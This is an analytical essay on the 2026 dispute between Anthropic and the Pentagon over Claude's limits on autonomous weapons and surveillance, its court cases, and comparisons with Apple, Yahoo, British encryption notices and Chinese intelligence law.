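The following figures are invented. Suppose the Pentagon wants a drone that identifies and attacks enemy vehicles, and expects 2,000 decisions to attack in a campaign. An error means attacking something that is not a lawful target. Someone with the authority to set the limit has ruled that the campaign may cause at most two errors on average. The highest acceptable error rate is then 2 divided by 2,000, or 0.1 percent.

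| Invented case | Error rate | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 0.3% | 6 |
| Current model alone | 0.5% | 10 |
| Current model, with a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten | 0.05% | 1 |
| Improved model alone, in clear weather | 0.1% | 2 |
| Improved model alone, with a tenth of decisions in snow, where it errs 2% of the time | 0.29% | 5.8 |

On these numbers, the current model would be allowed to attack only with a human reviewer. This rule is more precise than "all lawful uses" or a ban, and both sides can see what would change it. But the reviewer has to actually check each target. Someone who approves a target every few seconds may catch far fewer than nine errors in ten, so the Pentagon would have to test the person and the model together.

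The table shows that the improved model meets the limit only in good weather. In mixed weather it does slightly better than the human crews, assuming that their figure also holds in snow, but it still causes almost three times the tolerated harm. Testing cannot settle whether that is good enough. A commander could reasonably argue that the model should replace the crews. Others might think that people should make fewer mistakes too, or that society should accept less harm from a machine than from a soldier who can be held responsible.

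A campaign could also cause more wrongful attacks than the average. If errors occur independently, a campaign expected to cause two wrongful attacks on average has about a one in three chance of causing three or more. With the reviewer, the chance falls to about 8 percent. But real errors may not be independent, since every drone would run the same model and could make the same mistake on the same day.

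Proving a low error rate takes a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. They need separate trials for each condition that matters, such as snow or a column of civilian trucks, and would have to repeat them for a new model.

The calculation should also count the harm from not using the weapon. A missile defence system that waits for human approval may act too late, and the deaths it fails to prevent matter as much as those it would have caused by mistake. Anthropic could estimate how often Claude errs, but the Pentagon knows much more about what happens when a weapon is unavailable, so neither could complete the calculation without the other's evidence.

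### Why accuracy cannot settle the surveillance limit

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the government used a model to build profiles of 100 million Americans, and that one million of the profiles contained a serious mistake. Better models could eliminate those mistakes, but someone who objects to mass surveillance would probably think 100 million accurate profiles were worse.

One of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and an evaluator could count how often that happens. But measuring an error rate would not settle the company's larger argument about what AI lets the government do with information that it may already hold or buy.

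A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it. If he was right about the law, Anthropic's limit forbade very little that was legal, so the Pentagon lost very little by accepting it. But it is unclear what counts as mass surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's phone location records from a phone company. It did not decide whether agencies may buy similar records from a data broker. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased data.

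Analysts once had to read such records person by person, which limited how many people they could follow. A model removes much of that limit, while the rules on buying the records stay the same. In a report declassified in 2023, a panel advising the director of national intelligence had already warned that commercial data covers nearly everyone and can be as sensitive as information the government once obtained only by targeting a particular person.

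Courts could rule on a particular programme if someone brought a case, but secret surveillance is hard to challenge. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by five votes to four because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government would intercept their communications. In the Washington case, the closest ordinary Americans came to being represented was through outside briefs, including one supporting Anthropic from the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026).

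### What Congress has and has not decided

Congress can bind both the Pentagon and AI developers. It could require a person to approve every lethal attack, bar the Pentagon from buying Americans' location data, or bar suppliers from restricting lawful military uses. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and control their funding. A president might object that some rules interfere with his command in the field, but that argument is weak against a rule about what the Pentagon may buy.

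So far Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09 and report to them on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress went further on nuclear weapons in December 2024, making it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of human control over their use, but it has passed no similar statement for other weapons. In April 2026 Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI.

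Surveillance law has come closer to changing. In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on the bill. That month, the House also split 212 to 212 on requiring a warrant before officials search foreign intelligence databases for Americans' communications, and the proposal failed. These votes show that the House was closely divided over the adequacy of surveillance law well before Anthropic raised the issue, though neither vote concerned Claude.

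### Who should have the last word?

Hegseth said the commander in chief and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer's organisation, which supports him, made a more careful argument to the Washington court. It said that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or change critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Voters can remove a president who fights badly but not Amodei, and a soldier who depends on Claude never agreed to his terms. MeriTalk reported that, after the September ruling, Michael said soldiers would sleep better knowing no company could "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

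The best reply is that command over the military does not include command over its suppliers. The Pentagon could have rejected Claude and still made every decision about the war. As Lawfare wrote, "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." This reply works only if the Pentagon has other suppliers. If every frontier developer refused the same uses, the companies together would be setting military policy, and dropping one of them would not help. That had not happened in 2026, because OpenAI, Google and others signed with the Pentagon.

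Amodei based the case for the developer on its knowledge of the model. In an email to Michael on 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon conducts operations. Anthropic's usage policy also refers to applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". Similarly, a crane manufacturer states the heaviest load its cranes can lift, and customers do not normally treat this as an attempt to control how they build.

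But a crane's load limit comes from tests that the customer can read. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is a moral reason and gives its engineers no special authority over other citizens. Even its technical knowledge is incomplete, because it cannot see the military's prompts and does not know what alternatives a commander has. A developer's knowledge of how its model fails is a good reason to consult it before the decision, but does not determine how much risk a country should accept in a war.

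The developer can answer that it claimed the final say only over what it would sell, not over the war. This is Anthropic's most defensible position, but it protects Anthropic's conscience more than it protects the public, because the military can do the same thing with another company's model.

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the threat to use the Defense Production Act, has argued that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. A statute would apply to every supplier, so a developer would not lose business by being cautious, and the Pentagon would not have to negotiate its powers one contract at a time. It would also outlast a change of secretary or chief executive. Unlike the president, Congress includes the opposition, which matters when the rules cover surveillance of Americans.

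Congress is slow, however, and it is not equipped to decide that one model may attack vehicles in clear weather and its successor may not. It would have to set a limit on harm and leave someone else to measure whether each model stays within it. A commander could add that legislators will be tempted to ban whatever sounds frightening without seeing the classified evidence of what would be lost. Under an "any lawful use" clause, whatever Congress has not prohibited is generally allowed, so the decision stays with the Pentagon until Congress passes a statute.

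## What happened while the dispute had no final decision?

The government's measures had effects before any court ruled on them. Trump and Hegseth announced them on 27 February 2026, and people who used or sold Claude began acting on them that afternoon. The first court order came 27 days after the announcement, and the Washington ruling came 210 days after it. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies' models.

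### The timetable

| Date in 2026 | Days since 27 February | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 6 | The Pentagon orders the removal of Claude within 180 days |
| 26 March | 27 | Judge Lin grants an interim injunction |
| 2 April | 34 | The injunction takes effect |
| 8 April | 40 | The Washington court refuses to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion |
| 27 August | 181 | California ruling; Hegseth's six months end |
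| 1 September | 186 | The 180-day removal period ends |
| 25 September | 210 | Washington ruling |
| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the removal order. Lin dated it 5 March, while CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gave the date as 6 March, which moves the deadline by only a day. The deadline fell after the California ruling but more than three weeks before the Washington one. A win for Anthropic in Washington would therefore have come after Claude was removed, if the Pentagon had kept to its timetable.

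The Pentagon missed the deadline. No formal extension is publicly known, but by July a government lawyer was telling Lin that the move would take until 30 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move was announced as complete on 5 October. People familiar with the matter said that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

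The BBC could not explain the delay. Davies had allowed for exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Mint's *Pentagon could carve out exceptions to Anthropic AI ban amid legal battle*. A unit that wanted one had to show that the work was critical and had no viable alternative, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. Some of the late use may have been exempt, or the work may have taken longer than planned.

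Hegseth's department went on using Claude for another seven months, which weakens his finding that the matter was too urgent for a hearing first. The war with Iran began the day after his announcement and is a good reason to remove Claude slowly, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not answer the accusation in the meantime.

### Agencies and contractors

Civilian agencies acted faster than the military. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for federal staff. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

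On 3 April, the day after the injunction took effect, GSA put Anthropic's models back into its chat tool and its purchasing schedule, the law firm Wiley Rein reported in Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The ban on civilian use therefore formally lasted about five weeks. It is unclear how many agencies went back to Claude, because the government's lawyer would not tell Lin in July whether agencies had expanded their use.

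Defence contractors faced conflicting instructions. Hegseth's post told them to stop all business with Anthropic, while Davies's order covered only their work on Pentagon contracts. At the March hearing, government lawyers confirmed that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and said that the Section 3252 designation applied to a project only if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on it. By then contractors had spent almost four weeks working out what Hegseth meant.

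Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify companies, which had to certify by day 180 that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*, said most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. A company may not know, for example, whether an open-source component in its software came from Anthropic. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

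Some companies went further than the law required. Before the injunction, an Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Lin's injunction could restore Anthropic's right to compete for federal work, but it bound only the government and could not require customers to return.

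### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic's lawyer told the court in March that the government's actions put "hundreds of millions, or even multiple billions" of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. In a sworn declaration, the company estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. Anthropic made these forecasts as a party to the case, assuming that all the measures would stay in force, and they do not show how much it actually lost.

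The government offered no competing estimate. It cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, and the rise in the company's valuation from $380 billion in February to more than $900 billion. Lin gave the revenue reports little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company during those months.

That is right about the measures Lin had suspended, but the Section 4713 exclusion was in force the whole time. The growth is therefore some evidence that Anthropic could survive losing its Pentagon business, provided that everyone else was free to buy from it. In April the Washington judges had called the financial risk "relatively contained", and they turned out to be roughly right, partly because Lin, in another court, had suspended the other measures. The exclusion could still have cost Anthropic a lot of money while it grew, but nobody has published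 an estimate of what it would have earned otherwise.

### How rivals filled the gap

When Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. A senior Pentagon official said that xAI's Grok could also be used in classified settings, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. OpenAI announced its own agreement within a day of the blacklisting, but in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

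In September, Michael said that soldiers using Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", which is hard to reconcile with what the BBC's sources said about Claude's continued use. Michael had a strong incentive to describe the switch as a success. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some were contractors who may have preferred the old system.

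Users' accounts also do not provide a clean comparison between Claude and the models that replaced it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions rather than the replacement models. Users there could not build agents or connect the models to their email.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the slow removal showed that "these things are not just plug and play". This supports part of the Pentagon's case. The Pentagon needed seven months to switch suppliers, and during that time a supplier has more influence than an ordinary vendor. Thayer, whose think tank filed a brief for the government in Washington, argued that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful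 operations".

But the Pentagon was partly responsible for its own dependence. Michael admitted that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier could fall behind. If the military had been using two or three models in February, a refusal by one developer would have been a much smaller problem, and the Pentagon would have had less need to make threats.

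OpenAI is the only rival publicly known to have changed its agreement during this period, and it strengthened its surveillance clause three days after the blacklisting. One would expect the opposite if Anthropic's treatment had frightened its competitors into dropping their limits. But OpenAI was also under public pressure at the time, and most of the other agreements remain secret.

### The dealings that continued

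The two sides kept negotiating after the designation. In his email of 4 March, Michael called a deal "very close", thanked Amodei for sending his last draft quickly, and said he was "running out of time". Davies issued the removal order within two days, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

A month later, the government was dealing with Anthropic over a more powerful model, Mythos. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. According to its declaration, Anthropic had briefed officials at several agencies before giving outsiders access to the model, and it later gave government partners access and did some of the security work for free. Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April. Around that time, news reports said the White House budget office was writing rules for agencies that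 wanted to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if those reports were right, a branch of the department adopted a new Anthropic model about a month after the department had declared the company's products an unacceptable risk. One of the BBC's sources also said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models "throughout the whole period of the controversy". The use of new models matters more than the continued use of the old Claude models, because the government's main argument in court was that Anthropic might hide something in its next model.

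The Pentagon could answer that looking for software flaws is far less dangerous than running a weapon, and that it could fear the supplier and still grant an exemption with strict controls. It might also have had no good substitute. But it gave Lin no evidence that it had reasoned this way, and it is not publicly known whether the NSA had an exemption.

Different parts of the government treated Anthropic differently. The White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos while the Pentagon defended the exclusion, and in June the Commerce Department briefly cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. By early October, relations with the White House seemed to be improving. Trump had met Amodei at the White House twice in the previous week, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish broadcaster's summary of the BBC report. The exclusion nevertheless remained in force.

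### Did other companies become more cautious?

Lin found that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and the government did not dispute this. The legal test is how people would probably react, so she did not have to find that any particular company had stopped criticising the government. Anthropic itself had not stopped, and the Washington court noted in April that the company had not shown any chilling of its own speech during the litigation, according to Wiley Connect.

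Most of the evidence about other companies comes from briefs by people who wanted Anthropic to win. Four trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The passage does not name a company or give a figure. Lin quoted the same words from a trade associations' brief in her own case, so the two filings are better treated as one piece of evidence. The associations' members sell technology to the government and benefit from any ruling that makes suppliers harder to exclude. But the associations know more than outsiders about how the dispute affected their members, and a frightened company would probably prefer to complain through an association.

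The brief quite believably describes the burdens on the associations' members, who had to read social media posts for legal meaning and decide whether to rebuild products that contained Claude. But the burden of obeying an unclear order is different from fear of speaking. The associations also predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The largest companies showed little sign of this, and seven of them reached agreements for classified networks by 1 May.

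Microsoft was one of the seven. The Pentagon signed with it even though the company had filed its own brief for Anthropic in March, warning of "negative ramifications for the entire technology sector". More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. They evidently felt able to criticise the government in public, but Microsoft is a very large supplier, and a start-up with one important federal contract might not have taken the same risk.

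Microsoft criticised the designation but did not turn down the Pentagon's terms. Companies may have learned that they could speak freely as long as they signed. If so, the measures deterred refusals more than speech, which would fit the Washington majority's view that the Pentagon was reacting to a refused contract term. Deterring refusals would also be serious, because a developer that is afraid to refuse may never propose a limit.

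It is reasonable to believe that the blacklisting made some developers more cautious, but there is no good evidence of how many or by how much. Such an effect would be almost impossible to observe. Contracting specialists warned of a dangerous precedent in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026), published in the first week, when there was nothing yet to measure. Better evidence would be a draft contract from which a developer removed a limit after February, or testimony from someone who took part in the decision, but neither is public.

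### How delay changes the decision to refuse

A simple calculation shows why a developer might give in even if it expects to win in court:

**Expected cost of refusing = chance that the sanction stands during review × monthly loss × months until a ruling**

The figures below are invented. Suppose the sanction would cost a developer $100 million a month, and giving up its limit would cost it $150 million because employees would leave and some customers would lose trust in it. Suppose also that the monthly loss ends with the ruling, because the developer then either wins or accepts the government's terms.

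| Invented case | Chance the sanction stands | Months until a ruling | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary litigation | 60% | 7 | $420 million | Give in |
| Ordinary litigation, with an early suspension likely | 20% | 7 | $140 million | Refuse, narrowly |
| Faster forum | 60% | 1 | $60 million | Refuse |

The formula does not include the developer's chance of winning the final ruling, so with seven months to wait, the developer would give in even if it were certain to win. At these figures, refusing costs less than giving in only if the ruling comes within two and a half months.

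A small company could also run out of money even if its reserves exceed the average loss. In the first case the average is $420 million, but the developer loses either nothing or $700 million. If it has $500 million in reserve, there is a 60 percent chance that it runs out of money before the judges rule. A one-month procedure could cost it at most $100 million. Anthropic could afford to wait for two courts, but a smaller developer with the same legal arguments might not have been able to.

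An early suspension helps almost as much as a fast ruling in this example, but it is less predictable. Anthropic got one in San Francisco but failed to get one in Washington. The measures Lin suspended were in force for 34 days, while the exclusion the Washington court left in place was still in force in November.

A developer's losses may continue after the ruling. Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, and a developer that loses its case may no longer be able to accept the earlier offer. If so, a faster forum would bring the decision sooner but would not limit the losses from an unfavorable ruling.

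A faster forum would also have a disadvantage for the government. More developers would refuse its terms, including some with unreasonable limits, because they would lose less by refusing. But the government and its contractors would find out sooner whether the sanction was lawful. In this case, a ruling within a month would have come before most contractors had spent much on removing Claude from their products.

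## How have other disputes between states and technology companies been decided?

Governments and technology companies were fighting over phones, email and encrypted storage well before Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. The table shows whether each of four procedures offers an independent decision-maker, a standard known beforehand, a hearing on evidence, and a binding decision in time to matter.

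| | Independent decision-maker | Known standard | Hearing on evidence | Binding and in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Yes, federal judges | Partly: two judges read a law of 1789 in opposite ways | Partly: full written arguments, but no hearing in California | No: the FBI withdrew first |
| US surveillance directives | Yes, a specialised court | Yes | Partly: the company sees only some of the evidence | Binding, but Yahoo had to comply before its appeal was over |
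| British technical capability notices | Partly: a minister decides and judges check | Yes | Yes, some of it in secret | On paper, but not so far in Apple's case |
| Chinese intelligence demands | No | Partly: broad duties and few limits | No | Binding on the company only |

In these disputes, the state wanted data or wanted a company to weaken the security that protected it. None was about what a customer may do with a product, so they are only partly comparable to the Anthropic case.

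### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with the police. The FBI had a warrant to search the husband's work iPhone, and the county he worked for, which owned the phone, agreed to the search. But investigators did not know the passcode. They could not try every combination, because the phone imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

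On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's software that removed the delays and the automatic erasure and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. Pym issued the order at the government's request without hearing from Apple, but gave the company five business days to object.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. Judges applying that case ask how closely the company is connected to the investigation, how much the order would burden it, and whether the government needs its help.

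Apple estimated that writing the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, which is not much for a company of its size. Apple objected mainly that the software would be dangerous once it existed, because criminals might steal it and other governments would demand it too. It also argued that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The government replied that it wanted to open one phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. The government had a strong case on privacy, at least for this phone, because a judge had approved the search, the phone's owner had agreed to it and the user was dead.

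Two weeks after Pym's order, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make Apple unlock a drug dealer's iPhone. The government was asking for less than in California, because the phone ran an older operating system and Apple could extract the data without writing new software, as it had for about 70 other phones. Orenstein held that the 1789 Act does not let judges give the government a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant. His decision is better considered than Pym's order, because he asked for Apple's views before deciding, while Pym had not yet ruled on Apple's objections.

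Neither dispute lasted long enough to produce a precedent. The day before Pym's hearing in March, the government asked her to postpone it because someone outside the FBI had offered a way into the phone. A week later the FBI had the data and asked her to cancel the order. In New York the government appealed to a district judge, then withdrew in April after someone gave it the passcode. A magistrate judge's decision does not bind other courts, so the next company to receive such an order would have to argue the question again.

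The government had told Pym that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" of helping the FBI. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that FBI officials had not lied about this, but had not asked all of the bureau's own specialists before going to court. The head of one unit knew a contractor was about 90 percent of the way to a solution. Hegseth made a similar claim when he found that no less intrusive measure was available for dealing with Anthropic. An agency may sincerely believe it has no alternatives left when it has not looked very hard for them, and someone outside the agency is more likely to notice that it hasn't.

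The order to Apple resembles an order to retrain Claude more than an order to supply it without a contract clause, because Apple's engineers would have had to make something new. But Apple was not selling the FBI anything. It feared what other people would do with the software and did not object to the FBI reading the phone, whereas Anthropic objected to what its own customer might do. A judge had also approved the search of the phone, but none had approved the uses Anthropic objected to.

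### Yahoo and the surveillance court

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct companies, without a warrant for each person, to hand over the communications of people believed to be abroad. Yahoo received such directives in November 2007 and refused to comply, so the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to compel it. The court consists of eleven federal district judges chosen by the chief justice, and it meets in secret.

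Yahoo argued that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, because the government would also collect Americans' messages. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the government in April 2008 and refused to let Yahoo delay compliance until its appeal was over. The government then sought fines of at least $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began handing over data in May. Three appeals judges upheld Walton's decision in August, more than three months after Yahoo began complying, and dismissed the company's warnings of abuse as a "parade of horribles".

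Yahoo did win an important point when the appeals judges held that it could argue for its customers' rights as well as its own. Unlike the lawyers and journalists in *Clapper*, a company that has received an order can show that the surveillance affects it. A company represents its customers imperfectly, since its interests are commercial and it may settle, but it may be the only party able to bring the question to a judge.

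Yahoo also had to argue its case without seeing all of the classified rules that the government showed the judges, which covered how it chose targets and handled Americans' messages. The appeals judges published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that did not name the company, and the government did not let Yahoo be identified until 2013. Until then, other companies could read the result but did not know who had resisted or what it had risked.

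In July 2008, Congress replaced the 2007 law with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set deadlines for ruling on a company's challenge to a directive. A judge had five days to dismiss a frivolous petition and 30 days to rule on a serious one, but could extend these limits for good cause. Yahoo's case under the 2007 law had taken five months to get a first ruling.

Companies do not always lose in this court. In 2022 it ruled that a company did not have to obey a directive because it did not meet the law's definition of a communications provider, and the appeals judges agreed in 2023. The government then had to go to Congress for a different definition. Congress widened it in April 2024, over objections that it now covered far too many businesses.

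This procedure comes closest to Anthropic's limit on surveillance, but the judges decide whether a directive is lawful, while Anthropic wanted to forbid some surveillance that might be lawful. If an agency bought location records from a data broker and analysed them with Claude, it would not need to send anyone a directive, so a company would have nothing to take to the court. The limit on autonomous weapons is even further from what these judges handle.

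### British notices: the steps on paper

Britain has the most elaborate of the four procedures. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a communications company a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to build or keep the ability to help when the authorities later bring a warrant, but it does not authorise any surveillance. The required abilities can include removing encryption that the company applied.

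Before giving a notice, the home secretary must consult the company and consider the notice's benefits, cost, technical feasibility and effect on the security of communications, according to the government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025). She must also conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve her decision. The commissioner reviews it as a court reviews government decisions, which is less demanding than deciding the question afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the home secretary can ask the head of the commissioners to decide, whose refusal is final.

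A company that objects to a notice can send it back for review. A Judicial Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate, while the Technical Advisory Board considers its technical demands and cost. Both must let the company give evidence. The board has members from the industry and from the agencies that use the powers. Under the *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025*, it needs at least three members from each side and one other member to review a notice, with equal numbers from the two sides. The home secretary makes the final decision within 180 days of the company's request, unless everyone agrees to extend the period. To keep the notice in force, the home secretary needs the head commissioner's approval.

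During the review, the company does not have to carry out the part of the notice it has challenged. This is a large advantage over the Defense Production Act, under which a company normally has to obey while it objects. The government also gets some protection, because the company may not make changes in the meantime that would weaken its ability to assist with warrants.

Anthropic would have gained a lot from these steps. It could have explained before any penalty that it could not alter Claude remotely, and specialists could have checked whether the Pentagon's tests would catch a hidden change. But the minister who wants the notice still makes the decision, and the technical board only advises her.

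### British notices: Apple's case

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, its online storage service. The setting keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the protected data even when the police have a warrant. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that month, and it is still unavailable to British users who had not already turned it on, according to Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*. It is not publicly known whether Apple asked for a review of the notice.

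The UK government says that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the same should apply to online data. It says the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has long had. A spokesperson said that such decisions belong with "democratically elected governments and independent judges, not in the boardrooms of technology companies" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Hegseth made almost the same argument about technology executives, but he did not mention judges.

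Apple cannot keep a way to unlock only criminals' accounts, because thieves and foreign governments can try to get any key it holds. The first notice also seems to have applied well beyond Britain. In August 2025 a court filing described access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

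Apple took the notice to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialised court for complaints about surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* noted that no company had ever publicly appealed against such a notice, though some may have done so in secret. The Home Office asked the judges not to reveal even that a hearing was taking place. The judges said this would be "a truly extraordinary step".

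On 7 April 2025 the tribunal in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* allowed the public to know who the parties were and what the case was about (Singh and Johnson, 2025). It then planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026, much of it in public and based on assumed facts (Privacy International, *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*). Assumed facts allow lawyers to argue in public about whether a certain kind of notice would be lawful, without anyone confirming that such a notice exists. The judges then apply the answer to the real facts in private. A body that had to rule on military uses of a model could work the same way.

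The hearing never took place. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand as far as it affected Americans. The Financial Times reported that the Home Office issued a new order in September. That autumn, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of what it later called a change of circumstances. Figueiredo (2026) wrote in *End of Apple’s UK encryption dispute sheds little light on future privacy* that the dispute had given other companies little guidance.

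Keenan and Basri infer that American pressure led the Home Office to withdraw and reissue the notice, or to change it substantially. If so, talks between the two governments changed the demand more than any British safeguard did. Apple could count on American help because it is one of the most valuable companies in the United States. A smaller company, or one in dispute with its own government, would not have had that help.

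Liberty (2026) reported that Apple brought a second claim in July 2026 and that the tribunal notified the campaign groups that had brought a related case. On 19 November the judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that Apple had received a notice but did not rule on whether it was lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, about two years after Apple first went to court.

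The November ruling is most useful for how the judges treated a national security claim. In April 2025 the tribunal had said it must accept the home secretary's view of the danger unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. In November a different panel repeated that judges should usually accept such views, but added that this depends on confidence in how officials reached them. Judges had become more wary since a case in which MI5, the domestic security service, turned out to have given false evidence.

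The Home Office's evidence was not very convincing. Its witness said that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny the notice, although The Times had cited Home Office sources who confirmed it. The department said it had looked into the newspaper reports and found no government source, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment of whether the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm, as Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out. The British judges' treatment of this evidence is close to how Lin treated the Pentagon's fear of sabotage, and quite far from the Washington majority's approach. But they were deciding only whether to confirm something the newspapers had reported for almost two years. They may defer much more on whether the notice was necessary.

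The tribunal has also found a way to hear secret material. In September 2026 it held one part of the hearing in public, a second without the campaign groups, and a third without the groups or Apple. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued for whoever was absent. This is better than letting the government speak to the judges alone, though the lawyer cannot ask Apple's engineers whether a claim made in Apple's absence is true.

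A British notice could not have settled the dispute over Claude. It can impose only the duties listed in regulations that Parliament has approved, and those duties concern helping with warrants. An AI developer might count as a communications company if its product carries messages between people, but even then the home secretary could not use a notice to make its model choose targets.

### China

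China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies can demand "necessary" help, and people who obstruct them can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted. China's Counterterrorism Law of 2015 also requires telecoms and internet companies to provide technical access and decryption to the police and the security services. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data that those agencies need for national security, after what the law calls strict approval procedures.

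China's intelligence law requires intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect human rights, and it lets anyone report an agency that exceeds its powers. But the report goes to a higher authority or another part of the state, not to an independent judge. A company can sue most Chinese agencies under the Administrative Litigation Law, but the courts do not review acts of state in areas such as defence and foreign affairs, or steps that the police and security agencies take under the criminal procedure law. Even when a court accepts a case, the company normally has to comply while it is pending. Like the security services, the courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

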